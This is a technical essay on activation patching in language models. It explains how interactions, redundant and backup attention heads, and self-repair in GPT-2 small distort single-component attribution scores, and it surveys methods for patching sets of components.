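Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are, since switching between similar prompts changes h and r less. That follows from the formula, but the interaction depends on the distance between activations rather than between sentences. Changing two digits of a year is no bigger an edit than making a noun plural, yet the correlation is about half as high for the year edit. The size of the interaction is therefore hard to judge from the prompts, and measuring it is safer.

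Some benchmarks would not reveal the problem. Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of prompts.

A rank correlation weights every head equally, so part of the disagreement may come from the many heads that hardly affect these tasks. But the important heads also change rank. The next table gives average effects, measured in logit differences, over 1,000 prompt pairs for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The corrupted version of the sentence about Mary and John, for example, has three unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

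| Head | Role | Natural indirect effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover: copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from the wrong name | −0.021 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Makes the right name less likely | −1.614 | −1.249 |

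L9H9 has the largest natural indirect effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth largest total indirect effect. L9H6 ranks second by natural indirect effect and 142nd by total indirect effect. It copies the right name, yet the model does better on the clean prompt when we overwrite it, presumably because later heads respond to the change.

L8H6 and L5H5 show the opposite pattern. Restoring L8H6 in a corrupted run has no effect, probably because the corrupted prompt contains neither John nor Mary, so the Name Movers have no correct name to copy. In the clean run, the Name Movers depend heavily on L8H6.

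The natural indirect effect depends on the corrupted prompt, just as the total indirect effect depends on the clean one. So although it is also called the "pure" indirect effect, it doesn't isolate the head's own contribution. The 26 heads with the largest natural indirect effects include only one of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. The top 26 by total indirect effect include all nine, but that ranking puts one of the three Name Movers almost last, with the other two in the top twelve.

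### Two heads that both score zero

Interaction can hide a component completely. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 for a Japanese city and 0 for a Chinese one. If at least one of them outputs 1, a later layer adds 5 to the logit difference between "Japan" and "China". The difference is 4 for Kyoto and −1 for Beijing. We then run the Kyoto prompt and patch in values from the Beijing run.

| Patched heads | Logit difference | Score |
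|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | −1 | 5 |

Each head scores zero because the other one is enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

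Mueller, following Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends patching in both directions. Denoising does find these two heads, since restoring either one in the Beijing run raises the logit difference by 5. But both directions can miss them if the later layer also needs a third head, C. Noising A or B alone then has no effect because the other can replace it, and denoising either alone has no effect because C is still missing. Both heads score zero in both directions, even though the model can't answer without at least one of them.

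How often this happens in real models is unclear. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that the effects of several components would usually add up, so that each one would have a measurable score.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides some evidence from three small language models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (answer: Scar). Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and patched in their values from the question's first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often changed the answer to "Simba". He then patched all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

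Two separate subsets could each change the answer mainly because many cases started close to a logit difference of zero, where the answer changes, rather than because of overdetermination. This was much less common when the model had been confident. The neurons' individual effects also predicted most of the variation between subsets, and on average a subset's effect was only about a fifth less than the sum of its members' effects. The experiment couldn't have found a pair like A and B, though, because Yavuz chose the neurons by their individual effects.

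Partial redundancy is easier to find. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on a task that required naming a later year. Ablating feed-forward layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate effects.

### Backups and self-repair

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's does nothing, but his would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. This is called preemption, and researchers have found it in language models.

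*Interpretability in the Wild*, which described the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, reported that the model has backup heads that contribute more to the answer when the Name Movers are removed. It suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might be the cause. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported the same behavior in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

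When the researchers overwrote an attention layer in that model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore comes partly from weaker suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) also found this in GPT-2 small, where the two heads that make the right name less likely account for 39 percent of the self-repair. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress when the Name Movers are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in another model on a million tokens of general text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was never complete.

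A small change to the Kyoto example turns it into a case of preemption. Suppose head B comes after head A and outputs 1 only if the city is Japanese and A does not output 1. In an ordinary Kyoto run, A is 1 and B is 0. If we overwrite A with its Beijing value, B outputs 1 and the logit difference stays at 4, so A scores zero. Overwriting B changes nothing, because B is 0 for both cities. Denoising finds A but misses B, again because B is 0 for both cities.

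In this example, noising misses both the primary component and the backup. Mueller says that single ablations would miss only the backup, which is true if the repair is partial.

B's score of zero is correct as a statement about mediation, since B carries none of the difference between Kyoto and Beijing in an intact model, but it is a poor guide to what will happen if someone removes A. An engineer who wanted to stop the model from saying "Japan" might delete the head with the highest denoising score and find that nothing had changed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small lowers the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

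A score also combines all of a component's downstream effects, which can cancel out. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a head can be essential to an important later component and still have no effect on the output. Mueller suggests using the later component's activation as the outcome. He tried this on a component in a small model, one that promotes the next number in a list. An earlier study of its effect on the output had found nothing feeding into it. Using its activation as the outcome, he traced it back to components that detect numbers and lists of numbers.

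### When removing more does less damage

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then draw conclusions about a whole circuit. For two components patched together,

joint effect = score of A + score of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is how much either component's score changes once we have patched the other. In the first Kyoto example, it is 5. With more components, there is an interaction term for every pair, every group of three and so on, and none of these appear in the individual scores.

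Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how large they can be by patching whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small with values from the prompts that contain unrelated names.

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching every head does less damage than patching the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the circuit and the other heads acted independently, patching them all would have reduced the difference by 6.19. While the circuit is intact, the other heads help the model find the right name. Once the circuit is patched, they push the model toward the wrong one, so patching them too restores about 1.1 of the lost difference. As a share of the total effect, the circuit's effect is therefore 129 percent.

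### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. This takes little compute for single heads. Every head uses the same clean and corrupted runs, so computing both indirect effects for all 144 heads takes 290 runs per prompt pair.

The results can suggest what a head does. The Name Movers have large natural indirect effects and negative interactions, as we would expect if other heads can compensate for them. Heads that help detect the repeated name have natural indirect effects near zero and positive interactions, because they matter only when the rest of the model runs on a prompt with a repeated name.

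But a head's interaction doesn't show which other components are involved. Four of the backup heads behave much like Name Movers and have negative interactions, but patching the Name Movers changed the score of three of them by less than 0.02. A negative interaction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a head matters more when the Name Movers are gone. L10H2, another backup head, has a much smaller interaction, but the same patch raised its score from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

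Finding which heads interact requires patching them in pairs, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. The interaction also changes with the corrupted prompt and the scale used to measure the outcome. It could be interpreted here partly because earlier researchers had already worked out the heads' roles by removing them in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that other models and tasks may not divide so neatly. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the natural indirect effect also varied between prompts by more than its average size, so a paper should report the spread along with the mean.

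### Patching sets of components

The direct way to test for redundancy is to patch several components at once. Testing every subset would reveal any redundancy among the chosen components, for the chosen prompts and replacement values, but the number of subsets doubles with each added component. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, while 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³.

Searches like the greedy and gradient methods that Yan and colleagues compared avoid most of that work but can miss components. In the first Kyoto example, a greedy search that uses noising has no basis for adding A or B first, because each scores zero until the other is in the set. More than one set may also pass the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a search that returns structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits for different inputs.

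*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined all 45 pairs among ten heads of the circuit for indirect object identification, and distinguished redundancy from cases where two heads do something together that neither does alone. Three heads, including L9H9, had almost no effect when ablated individually but substantial joint effects. Looking only at pairs is a compromise, because it misses a third backup that covers for two others.

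Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a primary set of components that researchers already know about. They remove that set, then rank every other head by how much the effect of removing it increases. In the preemption example, removing B has no effect while A works and an effect of 5 once A is gone, so B's score is 5. An irrelevant head scores zero. They prove that measuring again after removing the primary set can be necessary, because a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and individual effects in the intact model. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of heads.

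With the three Name Movers as the primary set, the method had a 94 percent chance of ranking a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head. For the best score that used only the intact model, the chance was 67 percent. This comparison favors the method, because the original researchers had identified the backups with nearly the same test, removing the Name Movers and seeing which heads then had an effect. For other head groups, where no list of known backups exists, the ranking agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12, though the correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases.

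Someone must also supply the primary set, so the method can't discover two unknown components that mask each other's effects. Gong and colleagues remove heads by setting them to zero, so their scores aren't effects of a change in the prompt. That may partly explain why their findings about the backups differ from those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that several backups hardly responded.

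### Interventional effects for many components

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when a treatment acts through several mediators. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) explains a solution that Vansteelandt and Daniel proposed in 2017. They define a separate interventional effect through each mediator and another for the mediators' dependence on one another. Researchers can use this approach without knowing which mediator affects which.

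Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, adapt this approach to neural networks. For two mediators A and B, their version of the effect through A is

mean of Y(x, G_A(x), G_B(x*)) − Y(x, G_A(x*), G_B(x*))

where G_A(x) is again a random draw from the values A takes under x. The total effect is then the direct effect, plus the effect through each mediator, plus a remainder for interactions between mediators.

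Holding the other mediators fixed stops them from responding. In the preemption example, the effect through A is 5 and the effect through B is zero, because B can't switch on when A fails. This fairly describes the intact model, but it leaves out the repair B would make if it were free to respond.

To measure how much each mediator contributes, Rountree and colleagues switch the mediators from one condition to the other one at a time and average over every possible order. This average, called a Shapley value, divides interactions evenly among the mediators involved. Suppose A and B together carry a total effect of 5 and neither affects the other. With a single pair of prompts, each draw has only one possible value, and the results are as follows.

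| How the later layer combines A and B | Effect through each, with the other at its reference value | Remainder | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The two contributions add up | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Each head gets 2.5 in every row, so the averages always add up to the total and neither redundant head scores zero. But the average is the same for a head with a backup as for a head that is useless alone. A paper that reports the average should also report the remainder.

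Rountree and colleagues take a trained network, which is not a language model, and add new output layers that represent named concepts. In one task, one aircraft follows another, and the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive", two of which apply at any moment. The new layers can use information about the situation only through the concepts, so no path bypasses them. Penalties during training push the effects of absent concepts toward zero and make the remaining effects add up.

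In that task, 94.5 percent of the measured effect passed through the concepts that applied, compared with 50.0 percent in an earlier design, which is what we would expect if all four concepts mattered equally. Without the extra penalties, the figure was still 88.1 percent, so most of the improvement came from the architecture.

The method requires someone to label the concepts accurately. In a separate set of runs, making 10 percent of the labels wrong lowered the figure from 97.3 to 71.6 percent, although the network still identified the concepts almost as accurately. The new layers may also do the task less well. In a driving game, their error was about 28 times that of the earlier design, though both could complete the track. The results describe the new output layers, not how the original network reached its decisions.

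Researchers could calculate interventional effects for the heads of an existing language model without training anything. The method's main advantage is that it works without knowing the order in which the heads act, but researchers already know that order. They would still have to sample from an enormous number of possible orders, and drawing each head's value from a different prompt would produce combinations of activations that no single prompt produces.
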